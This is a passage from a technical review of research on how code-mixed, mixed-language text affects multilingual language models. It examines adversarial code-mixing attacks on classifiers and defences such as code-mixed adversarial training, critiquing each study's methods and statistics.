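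Newer language models do not always have trouble comparing sentences across languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) generated premise–hypothesis pairs from logical relations and translated them. Mixing languages did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it. They suggest that the varied wording produced by translation acts as regularisation, which usually means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. This explanation is odd because the models were not being trained during the test. Word matching may instead be of little use on pairs built from logic, so a model loses nothing without it.

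### Representations grouped by language

Tan and Joty used t-SNE to plot the vector, or list of numbers, that XLM-R base computes for each XNLI sentence. This method arranges points on a page so that vectors that are close to each other tend to stay close. When the model was trained only on English examples, the Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed separate clusters.

If the vectors depended only on meaning, a sentence and its translations would lie close together, and t-SNE could not sort them by language. Tan and Joty conclude that XLM-R seems to keep languages in separate regions. After code-mixed training, t-SNE separated the languages much less successfully.

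Clusters like these show that the vectors contain information about the language, but not that the classifier uses it. The distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot mean little, and the picture can change with the method's settings. A plot without clusters doesn't prove that the information is gone, because two dimensions cannot show everything in a vector of several hundred numbers.

These plots are also weak evidence about mixing, because none of the plotted sentences is mixed. Each plotted vector comes from a single sentence, whereas the classifier normally reads a premise and a hypothesis together. The clusters also don't match the results of the attack. Tan and Joty list Hindi, but not French, among the languages with distinct clusters, yet phrases from the two languages lowered XLM-R base's accuracy by almost the same amount.

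According to the survey by Mazumder and Anil, studies of code-mixed sentences find that encoders connect these sentences only loosely to either of their two languages. Training on Hindi–English mixtures brings the mixed text closer to English but weakens the match between English and Hindi.

### Foreign nouns in English and English nouns in other languages

Mohamed and colleagues tested whether the language of the inserted words matters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in their test items, following the linguists' constraints. In one version, it replaced English nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, and in the other it replaced nouns in those languages with English ones. They then gave the altered items to eight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, averaged over the three tests.

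| Model and other language | English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 70B, German | 70 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

Foreign nouns lowered every model's score on English text. Llama 70B's score fell from 70% to 66% or 67%, depending on the language of the nouns. English nouns usually raised scores on text in other languages, especially when the model was weak in the language. Mistral 7B's score rose from 35% to 48% in Arabic. The only drop was one point, for Qwen 7B in Chinese.

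Mohamed and colleagues call this a structural imbalance, in which foreign words disrupt a model's understanding of English but English words help it understand other languages. But for Arabic, the two mixtures are about equally hard. Mistral 7B scores 47% on English with Arabic nouns and 48% on Arabic with English nouns, and both figures lie between its scores for pure Arabic and pure English. The asymmetry comes mostly from comparing the first mixture with pure English and the second with pure Arabic. A model that simply understands English words better than Arabic ones would show this pattern regardless of which language supplied the grammar. Some of the gain from adding English words may also come from undoing translation errors, since the tests were originally written in English.

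Mixing languages also lowers accuracy by itself, as results for German and French show. Llama 70B scores 67% in German and 70% in English, but only 66% on English with German nouns. Qwen 72B does three points worse on English with French nouns than on plain French. Poor knowledge of the embedded language can't explain these results. The drop is small, and it is only visible in languages that the model knows well, because the accuracy gap between the two languages is much larger elsewhere.

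The grammatical switches did about as much harm as random ones. Mohamed and colleagues had expected random switches to do more, because they look less like the training data. If models had learned the patterns of real code-mixing from the web, they should have handled mixtures that follow those patterns better. The result suggests instead that any interruption of English text by foreign words causes difficulty. If so, training on even crude mixtures could address part of the problem.

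The comparison is not entirely fair. Nouns carry more of a sentence's meaning than the average word, so the grammatical version removed English words that mattered more, which could hide a benefit from better grammar. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, most models did worse with random replacement than with other kinds of mixing.

The number of embedded languages made little difference. On the general-knowledge test, Llama 70B scored 77% in English, 72% with Arabic and Chinese nouns, 70% with French and German nouns, and 70% with nouns from all four languages. The number mattered more in Bumblebee's attacks, where added languages gave the search more switches to choose from.

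Mohamed and colleagues also tried telling the models that the text mixed two languages. Qwen 72B then scored between 70% and 72%, slightly above its 69% in English, although the English questions did not include this instruction. The model could evidently interpret most of the foreign nouns but had not been making full use of them. The same instruction reduced Llama 70B's score to between 50% and 64%, so the method is unreliable.

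### Language anchoring

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures where a mixed sentence lies between its two languages inside a model. It uses factual questions from Winata and colleagues' collection, each in four versions: one in English, one in another language, one mixture with English grammar, and one mixture with the other language's grammar. In English and Korean, the mixtures look like "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?"

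For each version, Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over the words of the question. They compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their measure, anchor bias, is

$$\mathrm{AB} = \frac{\cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{English}}) - \cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{other}})}{1-\mu}$$

where each $r$ is the average vector for one version. A positive value means that the mixed question is closer to the English one. The term $\mu$ is the average similarity between unrelated questions. It is above 0.9 in several models, which would otherwise make real differences look tiny.

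Across ten models, anchor bias in the upper half of the layers averaged +0.246 for mixtures with English grammar and −0.320 for mixtures with the other language's grammar. The average F1 score was also higher with English grammar (11.3) than with the other language's grammar (8.7). Both scores fell between those for English alone (14.8) and the other language alone (6.7).

Additional tests by Park and colleagues suggest that the choice of words matters more than grammar, although they emphasise the role of grammar. Mixtures with English grammar also contain more English words (59%) than mixtures with Korean grammar (40%). When Park and colleagues kept only questions with close to equal shares of English and Korean words, the difference in anchor bias between the two kinds of mixture shrank by about 70% in both models they checked. They also rearranged English questions into Korean word order,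 which lowered anchor bias from 1.000 to 0.647, and Korean questions into English word order, which raised it from −1.000 to −0.876. Word order therefore has an effect, but the sign of the anchor bias still matched the language of the words.

Anchor bias is not yet a good predictor of errors. Its correlation with the change in F1 was 0.485, with questions closer to English losing less. But this figure comes from twenty averages, one for each combination of model and grammar type. In all ten models, mixtures with English grammar had a higher anchor bias and a smaller loss, so the two would be correlated whatever caused the losses.

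In other results from the same paper, mixtures closer to English did not get better scores. Random mixtures were slightly closer to English than mixtures made with a language model to sound natural, but they lowered scores more, by 5.19 points compared with 4.37. Mixtures of English with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, were by far the closest to English of the nine language pairs, but their scores were still below the average for each type of mixing. The models probably handle Toba Batak so poorly that closeness to English doesn't help.

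A better test of the theory is to move the vectors and see whether the answers improve. Park and colleagues do this with a method called CANVAS, which leaves the model's parameters alone. It labels each word in the question as English or not, runs the model once, and averages the vectors of the English words in the last 30% of the layers. On a second run, it moves each non-English word's vector $h$ towards the English average $c$:

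$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,c$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.75 and is higher for questions that lean towards the other language. The correction raised average F1 across thirteen models from 8.79 to 9.61. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best result, rising from 15.80 to 17.53, compared with 21.4 on the English questions. On human-written conversations that mixed English with Indonesian or Hausa, four models gained an average of 2.58 points on multiple-choice questions. The correction can also make a correct answer wrong. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave 2018 as the year a fashion designer left college, and CANVAS changed it to 2017.

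It is uncertain whether these gains come from correcting the anchoring. Moving the vectors in a random direction gained only 0.13 points on average over the thirteen models, which supports the theory. But in a more detailed comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where CANVAS raised F1 from 6.81 to 8.75, using the average from an unrelated question raised it to 8.65, and a random direction of matching size raised it to 8.18. The result for the unrelated question can still fit the theory, since its English words may be enough to pull the vectors towards English. The result for the random direction is harder to explain, because it gave about 70% of CANVAS's gain without pointing towards English.

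### Factual questions and reasoning

Winata and colleagues used the full set of these questions, in sixteen variants, to test how well models understand mixed text. The eleven models lost an average of about 11% of their English score. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell furthest, from 22.30 to 16.48. Qwen3 4B stayed at 8.4, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model could answer few of the questions even in English.

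The models did best on mixtures with English grammar, which native speakers rated as the least natural. They scored only about half a point lower on mixtures with the other language's grammar, a much smaller difference than in Park and colleagues' tests. Reasoning before answering may explain part of this. Park and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 42% of its English score on mixtures with the other language's grammar. In Winata and colleagues' tests, where the same model wrote out its reasoning, it lost 14%. The two studies also scored answers differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

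Winata and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning, which was in English even when most of the question was in another language. They used GPT-OSS 120B to check Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning for mistakes, and it found more for mixed questions than for English ones. The most common mistakes were unsupported claims, unjustified conclusions and ambiguous facts. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that mixed input harms the reasoning and so leads to wrong answers.

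Their results for transliterated questions count against this. The judge found far fewer mistakes when the Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu words were in Latin letters, yet Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse on the transliterated questions in three of the four languages and equally well in Hindi. The number of mistakes the judge finds is therefore a poor guide to how many questions the model gets right. A model may also make an unsupported claim because it doesn't know the answer, even if it has understood the question well.

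### Newer models

Losses are now small in some models. Park and colleagues tested three models through their developers' or other companies' servers, which gave no access to internal vectors, and obtained these F1 scores:

| Model | English | Mixed | Other language | Lost to mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.59 | 17.71 | 16.05 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.97 | 16.86 | 11.28 | 3.11 |
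| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.42 | 20.78 | 9.34 | 7.64 |

The models with a larger performance gap between English and the other languages also lost more to mixing. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if most of the loss came from weaker knowledge of the other language. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most but still did best on mixed questions.

In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested nineteen models on instructions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Latin letters. The seven tasks include arithmetic, inference and sentiment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 61.2% at the heaviest of three levels of mixing. Sarvam-30B, which its developers had trained specifically on Indian languages, fell from 64.2% to 56.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 17.5 points. The Qwen3 models were the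 only ones whose scores did not fall.

Das and colleagues wrote all the Indian words in Latin script, so some of these losses may come from the spelling rather than the mixing. They also checked whether the mixed text kept its meaning by counting the character sequences it shared with the English original. That count is higher when the text keeps more English words, but it is a poor measure of whether the Indian words mean the same thing, so errors in the test items could account for part of the drop.

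Das and colleagues found that heavier mixing hurt performance more, whereas Winata and colleagues report that models performed better on denser mixtures. The two findings are compatible if models do better when the text contains more English. Das and colleagues started from English and replaced more of it at each level of mixing. In Winata and colleagues' Korean, Japanese and Chinese questions, the densest mixtures were those with English grammar, which tend to contain more English.

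## Training a classifier on code-mixed adversaries

In standard adversarial training, a developer runs an attack on the training sentences and adds the results to the training data. This is slow for code-mixing, because an attack like Bumblebee may run the model more than a hundred times on one sentence. Tan and Joty proposed a faster method called code-mixed adversarial training (CAT). It uses the attack only to measure how often each language appears in successful adversaries, then randomly code-mixes the training sentences, drawing languages in those proportions.

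The idea comes from an earlier paper by Tan, Joty and two colleagues, *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020). It describes an attack that changes the inflections of English words, such as "is" to "been". The researchers counted how often each inflection appeared in successful attacks, then picked random inflections for the training sentences according to those frequencies.

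### How CAT builds a training set

CAT starts by counting the switches in all the successful adversaries. If $l_i$ of them are in language $i$, the program draws that language with probability

$$f_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}$$

If 120 out of every 1,000 switches were in Vietnamese, for instance, its probability would be 0.12.

For each training sentence, the program samples $n$ languages and takes the sentence's translations into them. It aligns these with the English sentence and extracts matching phrases, as Bumblebee does. Then it replaces each English phrase with a match with probability $\rho$. It repeats this last step $k$ times, so each sentence yields $k$ mixed versions that draw on the same $n$ languages. The program handles premises and hypotheses separately, so the two sentences in a pair can contain different languages. Every mixed pair keeps the label of the English pair.

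Tan and Joty used $n=2$, $\rho=0.5$ and $k=9$. One of the training sentences they print is "Not much has sich innerhalb des Jahrzehnts verändert". The original was presumably something like "Not much has changed within the decade". Suppose the program draws German and Spanish for this sentence and divides it into "Not much", "has" and "changed within the decade". The German for the last phrase starts with the pronoun *sich* and ends with the verb *verändert* ("changed"), so the program has to insert it as a single block. The program then switches each phrase with probability 0.5. Here, the first two phrases stayed in English and the third became German. Another of the nine versions might start with a Spanish phrase, and about one version in eight would have no switches.

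Longer sentences nearly always end up mixing languages. One begins "Como ustedes γνωρίζετε, last enero hemos issued", which combines Spanish, Greek and English and means "As you know, last January we issued".

Setting $k=9$ is meant to keep the amount of training the same. Salesforce's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for code-mixing adversarial training*, gives the calculation. XLM-R base, the model in these experiments, was originally trained for ten epochs, or passes through the 392,702 English pairs. Adding nine mixed versions of each pair makes the training set ten times as large, so one epoch takes as many steps as ten epochs in English. At 64 pairs per step, this is about 61,000 steps, which Tan and Joty round to 60,000.

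### Sampling instead of searching

CAT does not solve the inner maximisation in the adversarial training objective. If $q(x)$ is the distribution of mixed versions that the program can make from $x$, CAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\,L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{k}{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(x)}\,L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

With $k=9$, the original sentences get a tenth of the weight and the mixed ones get the rest. The second term averages over random mixtures instead of taking the maximum, so a few mixtures that fool the model hardly affect it.

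Nine samples cover very little of what an attacker can do. Even with two embedded languages, a ten-phrase sentence has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions. CAT also uses at most two embedded languages per sentence, whereas Bumblebee can use all fourteen.

The training sentences are random mixtures, not code-mixed adversaries in the strict sense, because the program never tests them on the model. Tan and Joty acknowledge that a sampled sentence may not fool the model, and rely on the number of samples to compensate. They don't compare CAT with a version that draws all languages equally often, so it is unclear whether the counts from the attack matter. In the experiments on inflections, weighting the random choices this way did help on questions with an answer in the text.

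CAT takes much less compute than attacking the training set directly. The training set is 78 times as large as XNLI's test set, so at Bumblebee's speed, attacking the whole training set once would take roughly three to five days on eight GPUs. Repeating the attack for each of ten epochs, because the model changes during training, would take about five to seven weeks. CAT still has to align the sentences, which is its slowest step, but it aligns each one with two translations instead of fourteen and reuses the result for all nine versions.

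Experiments on English synonyms suggest how much robustness a developer loses by training on random substitutions instead of the worst case. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text with a similar one. It compared normal training, training on four random versions of each text, and training that minimises an upper limit on the worst-case loss. When an attack searched for harmful substitutions in film reviews, a small neural network's accuracy was 7.9% after normal training, 35.2% after training on random versions and 75.0% after worst-case training.

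Random sampling came much closer to worst-case training on short sentences than on film reviews. On an English inference task where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, one simple model's accuracy under attack was 40.5% with ordinary training, 68.5% with random sampling and 75.0% with worst-case training. The median film review has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and Jia and colleagues found that random samples did not prevent errors that required changes to many words. XNLI sentences are also short, but each phrase has up to fourteen foreign versions, so they probably fall between these two cases.

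Searching for adversarial examples during training does not always produce a more robust model, because the search is so slow that developers may have to stop early. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), a synonym attack succeeded against a normally trained news classifier 85% of the time. Random substitutions in the training data lowered this to 52% and took five and a half hours of training. A search during training lowered it to 35% but took 160 hours. On Yelp reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 30% with random substitutions but only to 60% with a search, although training with the search ran out of time before converging.

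Given these results, sampling was a reasonable choice for a training set of almost 400,000 pairs. But Tan and Joty did not train a model on actual Bumblebee adversaries, even on a small scale, so we can't tell from their results how much robustness CAT loses by sampling.

### Translate-train and DANN

CAT trains the model on labelled examples in fourteen new languages and also mixes languages within sentences. To separate the two effects, Tan and Joty trained another copy of XLM-R base on unmixed, whole-sentence translations, a method called translate-train. For each English pair, the training data included the original and its translations into the languages CAT had drawn for that pair, and training ran for a similar number of steps. Any advantage of CAT over this model should therefore come from the mixing.

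The control is good but not perfect. With two translations per pair, the translate-train model would train on three versions of each pair about three times each, while the CAT model trains on ten versions once each. Some of CAT's advantage could therefore come from more varied training data.

Translation also reduces the word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, as *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) pointed out. If a translator handles the two sentences separately, a word that occurs in both may get two different translations. The translate-train model probably trains on some such pairs, so the comparison may understate how much a model gains from no longer relying on word overlap.

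The other comparison is with a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Its adversary is a second classifier, called a discriminator, and the sentences stay unchanged. The discriminator learns to predict a sentence's language from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to do the inference task and to make the discriminator fail. If the encoder succeeds, its output contains little information about the language. *Adversarial Learning with Contextual Embeddings for Zero-resource Cross-lingual Classification and NER* (2019) applied the idea to mBERT with a discriminator that distinguishes English from one other language. The method needs text in the other language but no labels for it.

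### Results

The table below gives the percentage accuracy of the four versions of XLM-R base. "Plain transfer" is the model trained only on English, from the attack experiments. The fixed adversaries are the sentences Bumblebee found against that model, using all fourteen embedded languages. In a fresh attack, Bumblebee searches for new adversaries against the version being tested.

| Test | Plain transfer | Translate-train | DANN | CAT |
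|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text in fifteen languages | 74.06 | 77.25 | 51.86 | 77.10 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 35.10 | 75.46 |
| Fixed adversaries | 3.53 | 29.44 | 33.45 | 50.21 |
| Fresh attack, fourteen languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 6.54 | 12.63 |
| Fresh attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 16.02 | 58.58 |
| Fresh attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 17.52 | 48.20 |
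| Fresh attack, Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 12.05 | 49.14 |
| Fresh attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 7.06 | 38.16 |

CAT does not reduce clean accuracy. Its score of 77.10% is three points above plain transfer, but translate-train gets the same benefit, so the gain comes from the translations. The 0.15-point difference between CAT and translate-train is too small to be meaningful. On XNLI's separate development set of 2,490 pairs, CAT was slightly ahead, with 77.13% against 76.99%. These scores are averages over fifteen languages, and Tan and Joty give no separate English score for CAT, so gains in other languages could hide a small loss in English.

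Tan and Joty contrast this result with earlier work in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. The difference is less surprising given that CAT does not train on worst cases. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, worst-case training lowered the network's clean accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 81%. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, searching for substitutions during training lowered the news classifier's clean accuracy by almost two points, while random substitutions did not lower it.

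#### Fixed adversaries and fresh attacks

CAT gets 50.21% of the fixed adversaries right but only 12.63% when Bumblebee attacks it directly. The fixed adversaries exploit the weak points of the plain-transfer model, which differ from CAT's because the two models were trained differently. For CAT, these examples are therefore closer to an unusually hard set of random mixtures than to a worst case.

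Research on images has found the same gap. Mądry and colleagues' defended networks correctly classified more than 95% of handwritten digits and 64% of small colour photographs when the adversarial examples came from another model, compared with 89% and 46% under direct attack. A defence can therefore look much better than it is if it is tested only on old adversarial examples. A fresh attack on the defended model better measures robustness against someone who can query it.

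By that measure, CAT provides little protection against an attacker with fourteen languages. Its accuracy is 1.8 times that of translate-train, but the attack still succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 95% for plain transfer, with success rate defined as in the earlier experiments. Some of the remaining failures probably come from switches that changed the correct answer, and no training should protect against those.

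The method worked much better for inflections. The attack in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* lowered a question-answering model's F1 score from 87.71 to 73.26. After four epochs of training on random inflections, the model scored 85.93 on the original adversarial examples and 84.71 when attacked again. An English word has only a few inflected forms, so a few random versions cover the attacker's options fairly well. Fourteen languages offer far more options, which is probably why CAT protects the model so much less.

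CAT is also more accurate than plain transfer when the attacker has fewer languages. Its accuracy is 58.58% when the attacker has only Swahili, 20 points higher than plain transfer, and 48.20% when the attacker has Hindi and Urdu, 19 points higher.

#### Why DANN's score on the fixed adversaries is misleading

Tan and Joty describe DANN as more robust than plain transfer on the fixed adversaries, where DANN scored 33.45%. But XNLI has three equally common labels, so random guessing would also score about 33% on sentences designed to fool another model. DANN's score on pairs in two different languages, 35.10%, is also barely above chance. Its clean accuracy is 22 points below plain transfer's, and with one or two embedded languages, fresh attacks hurt it more than any other model.

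A classifier that always predicted *neutral* would beat all four models under the fresh attack with fourteen languages. It would score about 33%, because no switch could change its prediction. Accuracy under attack is therefore only useful alongside clean accuracy. CAT is the best of the four methods because it improves accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy.

#### Languages that were missing from task training

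Tan and Joty also attacked the models with Filipino and Indonesian, which belong to a different language family from XNLI's fifteen languages. None of the models had been trained on labelled examples in either language, but XLM-R's pretraining data included about 3 gigabytes of Filipino text and 148 gigabytes of Indonesian.

When Bumblebee used only Filipino, accuracy rose from 36.96% with plain transfer to 44.37% with translate-train and 49.14% with CAT. Training on translations accounted for 7.41 points of the 12.18-point gain, or about 61%, even though none of the translations were in Filipino. Mixing added the other 4.77 points. When Bumblebee used both Indonesian and Filipino, translation accounted for 63% of the gain.

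Translation accounts for a similar share of the gain in the languages that the models had trained on, at 60% for both Swahili and the combination of Hindi and Urdu. Mixing contributes more than translation only under the attack with fourteen languages, where the total gain is just nine points. A developer who already has translated training data can get more than half of CAT's protection against one or two embedded languages without mixing the data.

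CAT improves a model's accuracy on languages it did not see during adversarial training. Tan and Joty write in their blog post that the model performs well on these languages, but an accuracy of 49% or 38% is far from good on a task with three labels.

### Language-invariant features or practice with switched phrases

Tan and Joty believe that CAT leads the model to represent a sentence similarly whichever languages it contains. Training on many mixtures of a sentence with the same label encourages the model to treat *les gens* and "the people" alike. The model also can't rely on finding the same word in both sentences, because the word may be in a different language in each.

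Alternatively, the model may have adapted to how one program replaces phrases. It could learn, for example, to extract more information from the remaining English words, or to stop treating a missing word match as a sign of *neutral*. Either change would help against Bumblebee without improving the model's understanding of the other languages.

CAT loses only 1.64 points when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, far less than plain transfer or translate-train, which seems to support the first explanation. Each sentence in this test is in a single language, so the model must have learned something that applies beyond mixed sentences. In a workshop abstract, Tan and Joty present the resulting 3.45-point lead over translate-train as CAT's main gain in accuracy after controlling for the extra training data.

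But CAT chooses languages for the premise and the hypothesis separately, so its training data contains many pairs in which the two sentences are largely in different languages. The translate-train model, used as the control, presumably saw both sentences of a pair in the same language. The test is therefore much closer to CAT's training data than to the control's. A fairer control would be trained on fully translated sentences, with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another. If it did as well as CAT, mixing languages within a sentence would not be the reason for the gain.

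Tan and Joty used attacks with Filipino and Indonesian to try to decide between the two explanations. They reasoned that a model that had only adapted to its training mixtures would not do better on new languages. However, these attacks change only the languages and keep the same program, aligner and method of extracting phrases, so a model that had learned to cope with switched phrases in general would improve too.

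The gains suggest that both explanations are partly right. CAT's lead over translate-train is 8.05 points for Swahili and 7.57 for Hindi and Urdu, but 4.77 for Filipino and 4.93 for Indonesian and Filipino. Around 60% of the benefit of mixing therefore carries over to languages that the model did not train on, and the rest seems to depend on training on the language itself. The comparison between Swahili and Filipino is the most useful, because XLM-R had little training text in either and the plain-transfer model is about equally weak in both.

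Tan and Joty's third piece of evidence is that the language clusters in their plots became less distinct after CAT. But a model can lose information about languages without getting better at matching meanings across them. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) trained mBERT against classifiers that tried to identify the language. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply, but the model still did not represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages. DANN's poor results also show that training a model to hide the language can make it worse at the task.

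Newer models can also adapt to a particular mixing program. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, random word replacement lowered some models' performance by more than 10% compared with methods that take grammar into account. After fine-tuning on randomly mixed text, open models did about as well on it as on text mixed by the other methods. The fine-tuning also taught them the task, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling mixed text better.

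Testing the models against a different attack would better separate the two explanations. PolyGloss, for instance, switches single words using dictionaries, so a model that had only become used to Bumblebee's phrases should do worse against it. Tan and Joty had already written PolyGloss, but all the attacks in their CAT experiments use Bumblebee. They also don't report the models' accuracy on unmixed Filipino and Indonesian, which would show whether CAT improves performance in these languages or only on mixtures.

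### Test sentences and repeated runs

Tan and Joty write that the language counts for CAT come from the successful adversaries in their attack experiments, which they ran on XNLI's test sentences. The patent instead describes counting the switches in adversaries made from the training set. The paper's account is more plausible, since attacking the whole training set would use up the compute that CAT is meant to save. According to the earlier paper on inflections, its frequencies came from development and test sentences.

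If the counts did come from test sentences, the training used information that should have been off limits, but only fourteen frequencies, with no sentences or labels. The results also show no sign of an unfair advantage, since CAT scored 52.32% on fixed adversaries made from development sentences, slightly more than the 50.21% it scored on those made from test sentences.

A more likely source of bias is that the fixed adversaries and CAT's training sentences use languages in the same proportions, because one set of attacks supplied both. This would make the fixed adversaries easier for CAT whichever sentences the counts came from. Translate-train has the same advantage because it used the languages that CAT had drawn, so comparing the two is still fair.

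A bigger problem is that each figure in the table may come from a single trained model. Tan and Joty averaged their random-mixing baseline over five runs, but for the four training methods they report neither the number of runs nor any measure of variation. For comparison, the results of the 2019 experiments with a language discriminator on mBERT were averages of four training runs.

With 5,010 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.7 points, so random variation in the test sentences is unlikely to explain CAT's five-point lead on Filipino. However, this calculation leaves out variation between training runs, where accuracy can change with the order of the examples and, for CAT, with which phrases the program happened to switch. CAT's lead over translate-train is probably real, since it appears in all six tests with mixed sentences, but its exact size is uncertain.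 The finding that the lead is smaller for Filipino and Indonesian is also uncertain, because it is based on differences of about three points.

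## Other training methods: mixed-language pretraining, embedding noise and instruction tuning

CAT mixes languages in the labelled examples used to train a classifier on its task. Developers can also train a model on mixed text before it learns the task, add noise to the vectors that represent its words, or gradually increase the amount of mixing. With large language models, they can add mixed text to the later stages of training. Researchers have tested few of the resulting models against attacks. Most of the experiments measure transfer to sentences written entirely in other languages, and only one of those described here used code-mixed text written by people.

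### Pretraining on mixed requests

Birshert and Artemova tried to protect their flight-booking models before task training. A program took the English requests in MultiATIS++ and replaced each word, with probability 0.5, by its aligned counterpart in one other language. Doing this for six languages produced 29,304 mixed requests. The paper calls the method adversarial pre-training, but the program didn't use a model to choose the replacements, so the mixtures are random.

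mBERT and XLM-R then continued their original kind of training on this text, which consists of guessing missing words. The training program selects 15% of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It hides 80% of these behind a mask symbol, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% alone, and the model has to predict the original token in each case. If the program hides *sind* in "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario", the model has to find a German verb in a mostly English sentence. Afterwards, Birshert and Artemova trained the models on the ordinary, unmixed task data. Unlike in CAT, the models never saw a mixed sentence with its correct label.

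Under attack, the share of requests with the right intent and every slot correct roughly doubled for models that had learned the task only in English, from 5% to about 10% under the word-level attack and from 10% to about 20% under the phrase-level one. For models trained in all seven languages, it rose by about 15% in relative terms, from 14% to about 16% and from 35% to about 40% under the same two attacks. Both groups still got most of the attacked requests wrong, while the models trained in all seven languages got 83% of unaltered requests right. The abstract's statement that the method keeps performance "at a comparable level with monolingual data" is therefore much too strong.

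The method barely changed the fully trained models' accuracy on unaltered requests. Under attack, it slightly lowered intent accuracy for Japanese and Chinese and raised it for the other languages.

The gains were about the same against both attacks, even though the training program took its substitutions from the same source as the phrase-level attack. The word-level attack translates each word separately, so the gains were not limited to translations from the source used in training.

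But the improvement may come from the vocabulary in the extra text rather than from the mixing. The text consists entirely of questions about air travel, and it contains the words for flights, fares and departure times in six more languages. An English-only model could learn these words just as well from unmixed requests in those languages. Birshert and Artemova did not train a model on unmixed requests in the same way, so their results can't separate the two effects.

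Developers of large language models have also added synthetic mixed-language text to pretraining, usually to improve a model's weaker languages. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes models pretrained on a hundred times as much English as Chinese text. In these models, adding synthetic mixed text improved transfer between languages more than adding twenty times as much monolingual text.

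### Noise in the word vectors

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. A training program can change these vectors in small steps, which it can't do with words.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *kk2018 at SemEval-2020 Task 9*, used this method in a competition to classify the sentiment of Hindi–English tweets. For each tweet, their program computes

$$g = \nabla_{d}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot\mid x)\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid x+d)\,\right], \qquad r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

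Here $x$ stands for the tweet's word vectors, and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to *positive*, *neutral* and *negative*. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The program starts from a small random shift $d$, because with no shift the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Dividing $g$ by its length and multiplying by $\epsilon$ gives the noise $r$, which has length $\epsilon$. For example, if $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the length of $g$ is 5 and $r = (1.2, 1.6)$.

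The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot\mid x)\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid x+r)\,\right]$$

The first part, $L_{\text{ce}}$, is the usual loss for getting the label wrong. The second is large if the noise changes the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Liu and colleagues weighted the two parts equally, with $\alpha = 1$.

They trained XLM-R on 14,000 tweets and tested it on 3,000 others. The noise raised its F1 score on the test tweets from 0.718 to between 0.731 and 0.735, depending on $\epsilon$. On the development tweets, which they used to compare settings, the best value of $\epsilon$ raised the score by only 0.006, and the smallest value did not help. The standard error of a score near 0.72 on 3,000 tweets is about 0.008, so the benefit is probably real but small. The team won with a score of 0.753 by averaging the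 predictions of many models, so the noise was only part of the reason it won.

This is the only experiment here on natural code-mixed text, and it is encouraging in that respect, but the training tweets were natural too. Most developers who use synthetic mixtures do so because they have no such tweets, and the experiment doesn't show whether noise would help them. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop a large model from overfitting a small dataset, and they ran no attacks. Adding the competition's Spanish–English tweets to the training data made the results worse, so training on one language pair evidently doesn't always help with another.

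#### Noise as a substitute for foreign words

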